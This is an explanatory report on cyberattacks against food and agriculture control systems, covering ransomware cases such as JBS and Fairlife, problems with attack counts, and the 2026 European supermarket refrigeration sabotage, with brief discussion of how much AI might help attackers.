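# AI-assisted cyberattacks on farm and food industry control systems

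## What are the control systems that grow, process and store food?

Farms, food factories and cold stores run much of their machinery with small computers that open valves, start pumps and hold temperatures steady. Many of these computers are now connected to networks so that a manager or repair firm can monitor and adjust the machinery remotely. An intruder on such a network may be able to stop production, demand money for restarting it, or change what the machines do. AI models can now do part of the intruder's work. How much this affects the food supply depends largely on the machines and on what happens to the food or animals when one goes wrong.

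Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Information technology (IT) means office and business computing, such as email, ordering, payroll and logistics software. The controller that keeps a milk tank cold is OT, and the database that records whose milk is in the tank is IT. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), early OT ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols (the rules by which machines exchange messages) and was isolated from other networks. Cheap, ordinary networking has since replaced much of that technology and ended much of the isolation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (November 2026) that the food sector's growing use of technology has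 made it more vulnerable.

### How a controller works

Nearly all OT is built on the control loop, and NIST's description of it applies to a barn as well as a refinery. In a tank that keeps milk cold, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the chosen temperature, called the set point, and calculates how to correct any difference. It then sends a command to an actuator, the part that physically moves or switches something, in this case the compressor's motor. The milk cools, the sensor takes another reading, and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. People mostly stay outside the loop, watching readings and alarms on an operator screen, which they also use to change the set point.

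An attacker can therefore make a machine do harm without breaking it. If the set point is wrong, a working controller will steer the temperature towards that wrong value as reliably as it would towards the correct one.

In a factory, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery according to a stored program. A small installation may have one PLC working on its own. A larger plant has many, plus supervisory software that collects and stores their readings, raises alarms and sends them new set points. Engineers write and change the PLCs' programs from a workstation on the same network.

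Control systems also have connections to the outside. The plant links its supervisory software to the business network so that managers can see production figures, and the firm that maintains the equipment gets remote access so that it can find faults without travelling to the site. Some controllers are connected directly to the public internet. Security specialists call these internet-exposed devices.

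### From the cow to the shop

On a farm with milking robots, the first control systems are in the barn. Each cow wears a collar with a sensor. University of Maryland Extension's *Robotic Milking System* explains that the sensor controls the opening of the stall, and that the machine uses the collar's information to give the cow a measured ration while the robot cleans her teats. According to Pinzón-Sánchez and Reinemann's *Milking in Conventional Systems vs. Automated Systems*, the software admits a cow based on the time since her last milking and her expected milk yield. A laser or camera guides the robotic arm, which attaches four cups one at a time and removes each as the flow from that quarter of the udder falls. Other sensors check for signs of mastitis, an udder infection, and alert the farmer, who still has to maintain the equipment and handle whatever the robot cannot.

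A tanker takes the milk to the dairy, where the most important machine is the pasteuriser. The State of Alabama's *Alabama Administrative Code* describes how the continuous type works. A timing pump pushes raw milk past thin sheets of stainless steel, and hot water or steam on the other side heats it to 72°C. The milk then spends at least fifteen seconds in a holding tube, a time set by the speed of the pump and the dimensions of the tube. At the end of the tube, the milk passes a thermometer and a recorder/controller, then reaches a valve called the flow-diversion device, which sends it back to the start if it is too cool and otherwise lets it go forward.

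US states regulate the controls on milk pasteurisers, drawing on a model text, the Food and Drug Administration's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023). Under the State of Alabama's *Health Rule 420-3-16-AI*, health officers (or, at some plants, approved industry staff) test the pasteuriser's controls, and a new system gets official seals wherever the rules require them. *Compliance to Pasteurized Milk Ordinance (PMO) Public Health Control*, a white paper from the instrument maker Eurotherm, quotes a rule that the computer performing the public health function must not be under outside command. A fault in the pasteuriser could make more people ill than a fault anywhere else in the dairy, and regulators have thought hard about who may touch its controls. They were thinking mainly of faults and careless changes, but a separate, sealed safety device also hinders intruders.

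The rest of the plant has become more automated as well. Older control systems mostly monitored, so a fault in them could do little to the food. Dairy Foods' *Don't ignore the human factor in the transition to automation* describes what replaced them: a control room with many PCs connected to a server, which together run most of the processing in real time, and PLCs on the processing and packaging equipment. Tetra Pak's *Cybersecurity* makes the obvious complement to this, that each machine a plant connects is another possible way in. (Tetra Pak makes such machines.)

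After packing, food depends on refrigeration. A shop's chilled cabinet runs on the same kind of loop as the milk tank, but it is also set to warm up, typically overnight, to melt the frost (Gibson, 2026, *Cybersecurity hack caused supermarket fridges to heat up*). This routine warming is harmless because it is slight and brief.

### Three kinds of event

Headlines use "cyberattack on a food company" for three rather different things.

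A cyberattack can stop food deliveries by disrupting only a company's office systems. *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies* reports that an attack in June 2025 led United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods, to shut down its online ordering platform. After such a shutdown, food can stop moving even if a warehouse's freezers and forklifts still work, because staff don't know what to load on which lorry.

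An attack may also start in office computers and spread to the OT. These attacks usually use ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. If the ransomware reaches the computers that supervise production, operators can no longer monitor their machines and have to stop them.

An attacker may also target the equipment itself by changing a set point or switching on a function at the wrong time. In October 2026, attackers disrupted refrigeration in France by triggering the defrost function, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. Attacks on refrigeration controllers have since reached seven more countries, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Of extreme gravity'*.

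Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. On July 16, 2026, Coca-Cola announced that a ransomware intruder had reached part of the systems of Fairlife, its milk company, "including its production-related systems", according to the filing quoted in TechRadar's *Coca-Cola shuts down Fairlife dairy production lines following ransomware attack* (2026). "Production-related" could mean a PLC on a filling line or the software that schedules the line. Dairy Herd Management's *Fairlife Cyberattack Shuts Down U.S. Production* reported that the company had suspended all its US production without disclosing whether the attackers got into the technology that controls its equipment. The plants were restarting by late July, according to CBS News' *Coca-Cola resumes Fairlife milk production after hackers shut down plants* (2026). According to Food Engineering, Coca-Cola later said that the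 intruder had taken some data, that the milk's quality and safety had not suffered, and that existing stock had kept most shops supplied.

The public facts about Fairlife fit a ransomware attack that led the company to stop its own lines at least as well as they fit hackers seizing control of a dairy. Treating it as the latter makes the danger to food machinery seem much better established. The distinction matters because the two kinds of attack cause different harms. Losing the ordering system reduces sales and delays deliveries, while tampering can spoil food or hurt animals, and could make people ill if it got past the safety controls. AI may also contribute differently to each. A model that writes convincing emails helps an attacker get into office systems but does little to help them alter an industrial process. A model that can explain an unfamiliar controller's manual would be more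 useful for that. A rise in ransomware cases is therefore poor evidence that tampering is rising.

A short list of known tampering cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Food Engineering wrote in a comparison of the water and food industries that water utilities are mostly public bodies, so their problems become known, but most food companies will not talk about attacks on production equipment.

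### Why the equipment is hard to secure

The first problem with these systems is their age. NIST estimates that an IT component lasts three to five years and an OT component 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Food Logistics' *When OT Cyber Becomes a Food Safety Issue*, which gives an engineering firm's view, puts the working life of food plants' control systems at 20 to 30 years. It describes plants that still run Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014, because upgrading would mean replacing the whole PLC infrastructure. Some run XP in a virtual machine on a newer computer, which keeps the production line running but leaves the old software in place.

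Control systems are hard to update even where updates exist. An office computer can restart over lunch, but a production line may run day and night, so its owner has to plan a stoppage days or weeks ahead, after both the supplier and the plant have tested the new software. A plant manager can reasonably put off an update, because a bad one can ruin a batch, while the vulnerability it fixes (a flaw that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do) may never cause any trouble.

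Engineers designed many industrial protocols for closed networks, where every sender was trusted, and left out authentication, meaning any check on who is sending a command. A controller that uses such a protocol carries out a properly formed command from anyone who can reach it. NIST notes that many systems also lack encryption, error logging and password protection, and may not have the computing power to add them later. These controllers relied on isolation for security, so a plant that connects one to other networks removes its only protection. The usual remedy is segmentation, which uses firewalls and switches to separate the office network from the machines. Food Logistics describes the temptation to skip segmentation to save on equipment, which leaves a single flat network where an intruder in the office systems can move on to the factory floor.

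Finally, the owners of this equipment often do not maintain it themselves. An OT system may have only one vendor that supports it, and a plant that installs another firm's security software without that vendor's approval can lose the support. The vendor's technicians also log in from outside, and because one contractor's access covers many customers, an attacker who steals it can reach all of them. HSToday's *New Cybersecurity Guide Targets Rising Threats to Food and Agriculture SMBs* describes a guide from the Food and Ag-ISAC, the US food industry's body for sharing information about cyber threats, which warns that attacks often spread through connected vendors and service providers. In November 2026, an attack on Coolworld, a contractor that maintains the French blood service's cold storage, changed the refrigeration settings at some of the service's sites, according to a French press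 report cited by James (2026) in *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*.

### What is different about food

Most of this also applies to a paper mill, but a mill can stop for a week without its wood spoiling, while a dairy would lose its milk. Food supply also runs on a just-in-time model, so one disruption can cascade from processing through transport to the shops (Sivesind, 2025, *New Food and Ag ISAC Aims for Supply Chain Cybersecurity*). This time pressure gives attackers leverage when they demand a ransom.

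Crops have their own deadlines. A cyberattack hit Mackay Sugar, an Australian producer, in June 2026, while the harvest was under way. ThaiCERT's *Mackay Sugar, Major Australian Sugar Producer, Reports Cyberattack Affecting Operations* (2026) records that on June 12 the company got one mill going again by hand, to a limited extent, using only cane that growers had cut before the incident. Harvesting, delivery and intake had not fully resumed. (Mackay Sugar did not disclose whether the attack touched its OT, so this is another case that nobody outside can classify.)

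Animals can tolerate even less delay. A dairy herd needs milking every day, and returning to hand milking is awkward in a barn designed for robots. Pinzón-Sánchez and Reinemann list limited access to the udder among the drawbacks of automated systems.

The industry also consists mostly of small firms. CISA's *Food and Agriculture Sector*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists 1.9 million farms and more than 220,000 registered food facilities in the United States, almost all privately owned. Few have anyone whose job is security. GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026) mentions farms with GPS-guided tractors and networked soil sensors that are open to hacking because they lack basic protections such as changed passwords. Having so many separate owners offers some protection, since no single system controls all of American farming.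 But that protection is weaker than the numbers suggest, because thousands of farms may buy the same controller or rely on the same service company.

### Who attacks, and what AI might add

Criminals attack food companies for money, mostly with ransomware, and are interested in the machines only because a stopped factory gives the company a reason to pay. Government and military hackers may want trade secrets or a way to put pressure on another country. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FBI Notes Increase in Cyber Activity Targeting Operational Technology* (2025), US agencies said in a June 2025 fact sheet that Iranian hackers had targeted PLCs and other OT in several industries in 2023, including food and beverage manufacturing.

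Hacktivists break into systems for a political cause or for publicity. Evidence about them in the food sector is more limited. Carson and Logan (2025) examine domestic extremists, including animal rights and environmental extremists, as a threat to American food and agriculture. Because they study extremism in general, their work is better evidence of motive than of any skill with controllers.

A state unit can pose as a band of hacktivists, so attribution, an evidence-based judgement about who carried out an attack, is often uncertain. Ribeiro's *Food and Ag-ISAC finds 72 active threat actors* reports that the Food and Ag-ISAC counted 72 active attackers, including both criminals and state groups, among the more than 330 it monitors. The count does not show how many of the 72 could interfere with a PLC.

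An AI-assisted attack is one in which people use an AI model for part of the work, from writing scripts to running whole stages. The term covers both a scammer who has a model correct the spelling in an email and a military unit that lets one act on its own inside a network, so it doesn't indicate how much the AI mattered. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than the same attacker would without it. Experts who would have broken in anyway may only save some time, while a beginner could gain a great deal. Researchers try to measure uplift by setting people the same task with and without a model.

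The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. Even if AI helps attackers a great deal, the balance need not shift if defenders gain as much from the same models. Mario Daigle and Dylan Odd, in Carleton University's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argue that AI makes intrusions faster and cheaper, so small, scattered farms are now worth attacking. This is plausible, but the balance also depends on how AI changes defenders' costs, and a farmer with a twenty-year-old controller and no IT staff may have trouble achieving the savings.

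## What do cyberattacks on food companies usually do?

The typical reported attack on a food company infects its office computers with ransomware. Some attacks stop factories, but often the only harm is to data. For example, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) lists an intrusion at the American sugar producer Michigan Sugar in which the only recorded effect was a leak of personal data.

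The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes four ways in which a cyberattack can halt physical work. Attackers may disable or misuse the OT. The company may stop its machines as a precaution because it doesn't trust them while an intruder is in the network. The machines may work but need something from an IT system that is down, such as a production schedule. Or the attack may have hit a supplier or a major customer. Across industry, supply-chain trouble used to account for about 10% of stoppages and the other causes for about 30% each. The report no longer updates this breakdown because 65% of the public reports in 2025 were too vague to show the cause.

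The food cases with a decent public record mostly involve precaution or dependence on IT, as far as an outsider can tell.

### JBS and NEW Cooperative, 2021

The attack on JBS, the world's largest meat producer, is the best documented case, because congressional investigators obtained the company's messages with the attackers. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Supplemental Memo on Committee’s Investigation into Ransomware* (2021), the company's American arm processes about a fifth of the US meat supply. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as the criminal gang REvil, got in through an old network administrator account that had a weak password and that nobody had deactivated.

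JBS discovered the attack on Sunday, May 30, 2021. In a statement the next day, JBS (2021) said that the attack had affected some of the servers behind its North American and Australian IT systems, but not its backup servers. When the company later announced that the attack was over, it said it had responded by "voluntarily shutting down all of its systems" to isolate the intrusion, and that the criminals never reached its "core systems", a term it did not define.

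The 2021 cyberattack on the meat company JBS stopped many plants, but only briefly. Trend Micro's *Meat Supply Giant JBS Suffers Cyberattack* (2021), citing Bloomberg, reported shutdowns at the company's nine US beef plants on Tuesday, June 1. The attack also disrupted slaughter at 47 sites in Australia, where the agriculture minister said it had locked up the systems JBS used for quality assurance. This may explain why a meat plant would stop while its saws and conveyors still worked, because a plant that cannot record its checks will have trouble selling the meat. The Western Producer's *JBS paid $11M to end cyberattack* reported that cattle slaughter in the United States and Canada stopped for a day. WHYY's *JBS plant in Montco fully operational after weekend cyberattack* reported that one Pennsylvania plant with 1,500 workers closed on June 1, partly reopened on June 2 and was fully open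 on June 3. JBS announced on June 3 that all its plants were running and that it had lost less than one day's production.

REvil asked for $22.5 million, warned that the price would double, and gave JBS three days to reply before it published stolen data. They settled on $11 million. By the time JBS paid, most of its plants were already operating and it had working backups. The company said it paid to head off unforeseen problems and keep data from getting out. It also told the Committee's staff about the cost of rebuilding from backups and about the carcasses its plants had to process, a problem specific to the meat industry. The attackers had promised proof that they had destroyed the stolen data, but they never supplied it.

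In September 2021, as the harvest was starting, a gang called BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, a farmers' grain cooperative in Iowa, and demanded $5.9 million. Like JBS, the cooperative caused part of the outage itself by taking its systems offline to contain the attack. It improvised ways to keep receiving grain and sending out feed.

### When a company cannot take orders

An attack can be costly even when there is no report of tampering with machinery. In June 2025, United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies about 30,000 retailers, shut down its online ordering because of an attack that most observers took for ransomware. The attack impaired both order processing and distribution. Ginter and colleagues put the lost sales at $400 million and the cost of dealing with the incident at $25 million, which is more than twice the ransom JBS paid. The lost sales overstate the damage,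 since a wholesaler also saves the cost of goods it doesn't ship. The company reported a net loss of more than $50 million for the quarter.

Ransomware also knocked out the Japanese brewer Asahi's ordering and shipping systems in Japan at the end of September 2025. Brewing there stopped for several days, and staff took orders by hand. inside.beer's *Germany* (2026) lists Asahi, Germany's Oettinger, Belgium's Duvel Moortgat and Australia's Lion as brewers that have reported incidents in their production planning or administrative systems.

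The harm from such an outage depends a good deal on whether people can do the computers' work by hand. The Vladimir Bread Factory in Russia lost its office computers, servers and accounting system overnight on January 25, 2026. Its bakeries kept running at full capacity. The company had all its office staff work in shifts around the clock to process orders and shipments manually, but some shops still ran short, Kaspersky ICS CERT found.

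In 2025, attackers twice used floods of traffic to cripple the Russian state systems that track animal products. Meat plants that could switch to printed certificates kept receiving meat, but others were too automated to use paper. Processing stopped at many plants for the several days that the attack lasted. The attackers did not need to break into the plants' own networks to cause this.

### When the production line stops

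The case of Romina Mineralbrunnen, a mineral-water bottler in south-west Germany, is harder to classify. During the night of January 29–30, 2026, the company detected abnormal activity in its bottling and cleaning processes. It shut down its IT systems and internal networks and cut its outside connections, which left it unreachable by email or landline. Production stopped for several days. Deliveries continued at first because Romina had stock and its warehouse software kept running through the parent company, but gaps appeared as the stock ran down. Investigators suspect that intruders encrypted data to extort money. inside.beer does not report how much the incident cost.

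The odd behaviour in the bottling hall could mean that the intruders or their ransomware had reached the OT, or that the machines had lost contact with a server they needed. Either way, the restart took longer than repairing the computers alone would have, because a bottler has to complete hygiene and safety procedures before filling anything.

At Hazeldenes, an Australian chicken processor, the reported symptoms point more clearly to IT. Workers had trouble logging on to their computers in the week of February 16, 2026, and the company shut down the Wi-Fi at its main site on February 19 as the problem got worse. Industry sources said it could not fill some orders because it could not package the chicken. A ransomware group called DragonForce later claimed the attack. Hazeldenes did not confirm a return to regular production until March 30, more than five weeks after the Wi-Fi shutdown, while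 JBS, a much larger company, had needed four days.

Fairlife, the Coca-Cola milk company that stopped production in July 2026, is the largest of these recent stoppages. The halt covered four US plants but did not affect production in Canada, according to CBS News. On July 27, eleven days after announcing the attack, Coca-Cola said that Fairlife had resumed most of its US production. Just Drinks' *Fairlife restarts production after cyberattack, Coca-Cola says* reported that a group called Anubis claimed responsibility and said it had taken a terabyte of data. Coca-Cola does not expect a material effect on its finances, but a painful loss for Fairlife could still be immaterial to a company of Coca-Cola's size. Coca-Cola's wording about "production-related systems" still leaves open whether the intruders touched any OT.

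### How many attacks are there?

The most quoted numbers on ransomware attacks in the food and agriculture sector come from the Food and Ag-ISAC, which compiles them with the IT-ISAC, its counterpart in the technology industry. Its *State of the Threat* (2026), published in August, reports 295 attacks in 2025 and 227 from January to July 2026, 62% more than the 140 in the same months of 2025.

These totals change after publication. In February 2025, the ISAC's total for 2024 was 212, up from 167 in 2023 (AgFunderNews, *Ransomware attacks on food and ag expected to rise*, 2025). A year later, the 2024 total had fallen to 206, and the ISAC's first total for 2025 was 265 (Johnson, *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks*, 2026). By August 2026, the 2025 total had risen to 295.

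The percentages were not updated when the counts were revised. The August report says attacks surged 29% in 2025 "to 295 recorded incidents", but 29% is the rise from 206 to 265. The rise from 206 to 295 is 43%. The report also describes the total of 4,272 attacks across all industries through July 2026 as up 22.7% on 4,381 a year earlier, although 4,272 is the lower number.

Trackers can have good reasons to revise their victim totals. Some victims come to light late. Michigan Sugar, for example, gave notice at the end of January 2026 of a leak that dated from August 2025. Careful trackers also remove duplicates and false claims. Totals for recent periods are therefore provisional, and a growth rate that mixes totals from before and after a revision is wrong.

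The 62% also depends heavily on which months are in the comparison. These are the ISAC's monthly counts for the food and agriculture sector:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31 | 37 | 18 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 140 |
| 2026 | 31 | 21 | 32 | 28 | 40 | 31 | 44 | 227 |

The number of attacks in the first three months was almost unchanged, at 86 in 2025 and 84 in 2026. The whole increase came from April to July, when the count rose from 54 in 2025 to 143 in 2026. This is partly because the middle of 2025 was quiet, though December alone had 80 attacks, more than a quarter of that year's total.

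One gang can substantially change these attack counts. Greig (2025), in *Ransomware attacks on food and agriculture industry have doubled in 2025*, reported that the first quarter of 2025 had more than twice as many attacks as the same quarter of 2024. The ISAC attributed much of the increase to a gang called Clop, which had exploited a popular file-sharing service, although other groups were also active. The doubling did not last, and even on the revised figures the full-year increase was 43%, so projections based on the 62% figure need caution.

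### What gets counted

The ISAC gets its numbers from open sources, monitoring of the dark web (the hidden sites where criminals trade and advertise), reports from its members, and exchanges with similar bodies in other industries. Many ransomware gangs run websites that name victims who have not paid, so the numbers may miss a company that pays quickly and quietly. REvil promised JBS that it would "keep everything secret" in return for a ransom. Jonathan Braley, the ISAC's director, told Greig that a lot of ransomware "never gets reported". The numbers can also be too high, because criminals often exaggerate whom they have hit and how badly.

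Better tracking can look like an increase in attacks. If criminals attack 400 food companies every year and a tracker goes from finding half of the cases to finding three-quarters, its count rises by 50%, from 200 to 300, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. This has certainly happened to some extent. Across all industries, the ISAC's count rose from 3,508 in 2024 to 6,377 in 2025, and the ISAC credited the rise both to "an improved ability to track ransomware attacks" and to a real escalation. In the passage that Johnson quotes, it did not separate the two.

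Food Logistics (2026) published another tracker's count of 5,257 ransomware attacks in all industries from January to June 2026, up 20% from the first half of 2025. This count is nearly a thousand higher than the ISAC's for seven months, so the two trackers clearly don't count the same things. Because both show an increase, it is reasonable to believe that ransomware grew in 2026, but there is much less basis for an exact figure on its growth in the food industry.

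The counts also don't show criminals turning towards food in particular. The sector accounted for 5.5% of the ransomware attacks the ISAC tracked in 2024, 4.2% in 2025 and roughly 5% in the first seven months of 2026. The ISAC describes most of the attacks as opportunistic. Gangs, it says, look for any company with exposed systems, buy access from brokers, or send deceptive messages and attack whoever falls for them. Clop was a partial exception in 2025, when 9.2% of its victims were in food and agriculture. The ISAC has also argued that old equipment and tight delivery schedules make food companies attractive targets, but the pressure to deliver on time seems to matter more once an attack is under way, as it did for JBS, than when gangs choose a victim.

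Small farms are probably almost absent from this data. A gang gains little by publicly shaming a little-known farm. The farm has no shareholders to notify and is unlikely to belong to an ISAC. If its computer locks up, the farmer may just replace it, and no reporter will cover the attack. A worldwide wave of petty extortion against farmers could therefore barely change the count of 295.

The victim counts are also weak evidence about the effect of AI, because they don't record how the attackers worked. Attacks rose in 2026 while AI models were getting much better, but improved tracking, a quiet spell in 2025 or one gang's lucky find could each produce a rise without AI.

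### How many attacks have physical effects?

Ginter and colleagues use a much narrower count, which covers only deliberate attacks with physical consequences, including production delays, damage and injuries. They found 57 in 2025 across manufacturing, transport, heavy industry and critical infrastructure, down from 76 in 2024. Andrew Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells the kind of equipment the report recommends for protecting OT networks. The company has no obvious reason to announce a 25% fall in attacks, so the fall is more believable than the report's forecast that attacks will start rising again in 2026 and 2027.

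The 57 attacks on Waterfall's list equal less than 1% of the 6,377 ransomware attacks that the ISAC counted across all industries that year. This isn't a true rate, because the two lists differ too much. Waterfall's list leaves out hospitals and shops, includes some attacks that were not ransomware, and requires a public report in which the researchers have high confidence. The researchers say it is certainly an underestimate. But even if they missed nine out of ten cases, the proportion would be only about 9%.

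The 57 attacks also include some that touched only IT but held up physical work, which is why a report about OT can cover an attack on a wholesaler's order processing. If attackers still compromised OT directly in about 30% of cases, as they used to, they would have done so around 17 times across all of industry. This is a rough guess, because the companies disclosed so little.

The ISAC's and Waterfall's counts moved in opposite directions in 2025. Ginter and colleagues attribute most of the fall in Waterfall's count to a general reduction in ransomware, and cite a security firm's tally of gangs' own claims that was mostly flat from 2024 to 2025. The ISAC's count rose by 82%. Improved tracking could explain part of the gap. Less detailed public reports could also contribute. Many companies now disclose only that an attack affected "operations", without saying whether they mean the factory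 or the office, so Waterfall's list may omit attacks that would have qualified if the reports had been fuller.

In Waterfall's list, attacks by states and hacktivists doubled to 14 in 2025. Unlike most ransomware gangs, these attackers usually intend the physical effects of their attacks.

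## When have attackers tampered with food-sector equipment directly?

On the night of October 11–12, 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration equipment in about 700 French shops. Refrigerated cabinets normally warm slightly for a short time while defrosting, but these became hot and stayed hot for hours. Three weeks later, refrigeration failed in a similar way in at least 11 countries. The two waves are the clearest public cases of attackers using food machinery itself to do damage. France has blamed the first on an Iranian military unit, and nobody has established who was behind the second.

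### The October attack in France

Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), an Associated Press story. The freezers in one Paris supermarket got close to 40°C. The shop's director, Antony Bohne, saved most of his fresh fruit and vegetables because a supplier had received an alert at 4 a.m., but it was too late for the frozen food.

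*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) cites a French broadcaster's early count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. Within three days, the finance minister gave a figure of about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. The French authorities' report, quoted in ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026), also names Casino, Leclerc, Metro and Carrefour among the affected chains. Martin also lists butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food-processing plants among the victims.

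These businesses compete and have different owners. That would have given them some protection against an attack on one company's office network, but it didn't help here, apparently because their refrigeration controls were similar. Businesses as different as a butcher and a national chain can have the same weakness without knowing they share it.

Intermarché said it lost "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. If the early count of 300 shops was about right, even a €20 million loss would be more than €65,000 per shop. The wholesaler United Natural Foods spent $25 million dealing with its 2025 attack, so one night of tampering can cost as much as a serious ransomware attack.

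The fires were potentially worse than the lost food. The French report attributes at least 15 of them to the changed settings. Published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, but 15 fires in one night could easily have killed or injured people, since some were presumably in buildings with people living upstairs.

No ransom demand has been reported. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the French government described the attack as the first cyber campaign on its territory "carried out purely for sabotage purposes". A saboteur, unlike a ransomware gang, has no reason to leave the victim able to restart.

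Even so, the shops were restocking by Wednesday, October 14, although the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had warned the night before that the attacks were "likely still underway". Hazeldenes, the Australian chicken processor, had needed more than five weeks to recover. The French shops probably recovered faster because the attackers ruined the stock but left most of the refrigeration equipment in working order, so shops could refill their cabinets from the next delivery once they were cold again. The finance minister said there was no risk to France's food supplies but called the attack a "wake-up call".

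That same week in the Netherlands, Ahold Delhaize, the parent company of the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, shut down some systems as a precaution, which stopped home deliveries and left gaps on some shelves. The Associated Press covered this and the fridge incident in one article, but the Dutch national cybersecurity centre saw no reason to think they were linked. The Dutch case looks like another precautionary shutdown rather than direct tampering with equipment.

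### The November wave

The second wave, on the night of November 1–2, spread much more widely but did less damage. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by the research arm of an internet-intelligence company, lists 11 affected countries, not counting Britain or France. The first affected were Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia and Portugal, and later reports added Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania.

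More than 115 shops in 11 countries had refrigeration problems on November 2, according to *Cum au reușit hackerii să crească temperatura frigiderelor din șase magazine* (Dumbraveanu, 2026). That is about ten shops per country, compared with 700 in France alone in October. The attackers may have had fewer targets because some owners had taken their controls off the internet after the French attack. They may also have been different people who had prepared less.

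The most precise timing comes from Romania, where six shops were affected. Dan Cîmpean, the director of the national cybersecurity agency, said that the changes began at about 1:30 a.m. and were discovered only at 8 a.m. In both waves, then, equipment overheated for roughly six hours before anyone dealt with it. An alarm that woke someone after 20 minutes would have saved most of the food, regardless of who the attackers were or how they got in.

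The British cases are less clear. Martin includes British meat suppliers among the businesses hit, while DomainTools Investigations describes attempted intrusions at meat-processing businesses. Both descriptions could be accurate if the attackers got in but achieved little, but it would be wrong to count Britain among the countries where meat spoiled in warehouses.

The most alarming target was outside the food industry. Attackers changed the refrigeration settings at three sites of the French blood service. They tried to raise temperatures to extremely high levels but did not damage any blood products or samples, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). DomainTools Investigations attributes this to independent monitoring, meaning thermometers and alarms that do not rely on the controller under attack. Staff moved some of the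 blood to other cold stores.

The blood service attack may not belong with the supermarket attacks. The French press report on the contractor Coolworld suggests that the intruders reached the blood service through the firm that maintains its cold storage, and accounts of the supermarket attacks mention no such route. People call the incidents a "second wave" because they happened within days of each other and looked alike, but that doesn't show that the same people were responsible.

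### The warnings

Security researchers knew of the weakness well before October. In 2025, CISA published an advisory on three vulnerabilities in refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Researchers at the OT security company Claroty later showed that an attacker who controlled such a device could stop the cooling while staff still saw normal temperatures. They also found more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet. Martin mentioned both warnings in his first report on the French attack and said it was not known whether the attackers had used those flaws.

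The link was plausible because the broadcaster that counted the shops had also reported that the attackers targeted older versions of Danfoss software, and Intermarché's owner said that Danfoss managed the affected systems. When Martin wrote, Danfoss had not confirmed that its products were the target.

DomainTools Investigations concluded in mid-November that the controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords and configurations. If that is right, the attackers did not need any of the vulnerabilities in the advisory, and a fully updated controller with its original password would have been no safer than an outdated one. But this is an outside firm's assessment, and the French advice to shops covered both software updates and passwords, which fits either explanation. No public evidence has yet tied the 2025 flaws to either wave.

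Whether the attackers used a software flaw or a default password affects who should have prevented the attack. The maker is responsible for fixing flaws in its software. The installer or the shop usually leaves a default password in place, although the maker can design a device not to run until someone changes it. Claroty's figure can't show which weakness the attackers used, because it counts exposed devices without showing how many had a flaw or a weak password.

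There may also have been more immediate signs. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reported that hackers were examining refrigeration systems some weeks in advance. It is hard to say how useful this warning was, because criminals, researchers and curious amateurs probe internet-connected devices all the time, and almost none of this probing leads to refrigeration failures at 700 supermarkets. Probing of one unusual type of equipment stands out more, but only to someone monitoring that equipment, and few shops have anyone who does.

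### Who was responsible?

Statements about the refrigeration attacks by France, two pro-Russian groups and a Romanian official seem to contradict each other, mostly because they don't all refer to the same attacks.

On November 9, France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre published a five-page report attributing the October supermarket attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The centre brings together ANSSI, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. Martin notes that the report does not address the November wave, and Poireault notes that the attribution leaves out the blood service. The later Irish Times headline, *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), therefore sounds broader than the French finding.

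French investigators found Farsi words in the traces the attackers left, along with internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. They also found tools and infrastructure that the attackers had used to scout other industrial equipment, and methods that matched Shahid Kaveh's earlier campaigns. According to ANSSI, the hackers also targeted control equipment at several small hydroelectric plants the same night, causing moderate disruption. This fits a group with a general interest in industrial controllers better than one targeting supermarkets in particular.

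Shahid Kaveh seems likely to have carried out the October attack, but the public evidence does not prove it. The language and the addresses are weak evidence on their own, because anyone who wants to look Iranian can leave some Farsi behind and route an attack through a computer in Iran. An overlap in tools and infrastructure is harder to fake, but it is also the hardest part for outsiders to check from the published accounts. DomainTools Investigations correctly objects that nobody independent has verified the French evidence, though intelligence services often hold evidence that they cannot publish. Poireault also points out that France has rarely blamed a particular country for a cyberattack, and this time it summoned the ambassador and sought arrest warrants. A government that takes these steps is usually convinced that it is right, though governments have been convinced of false things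 before.

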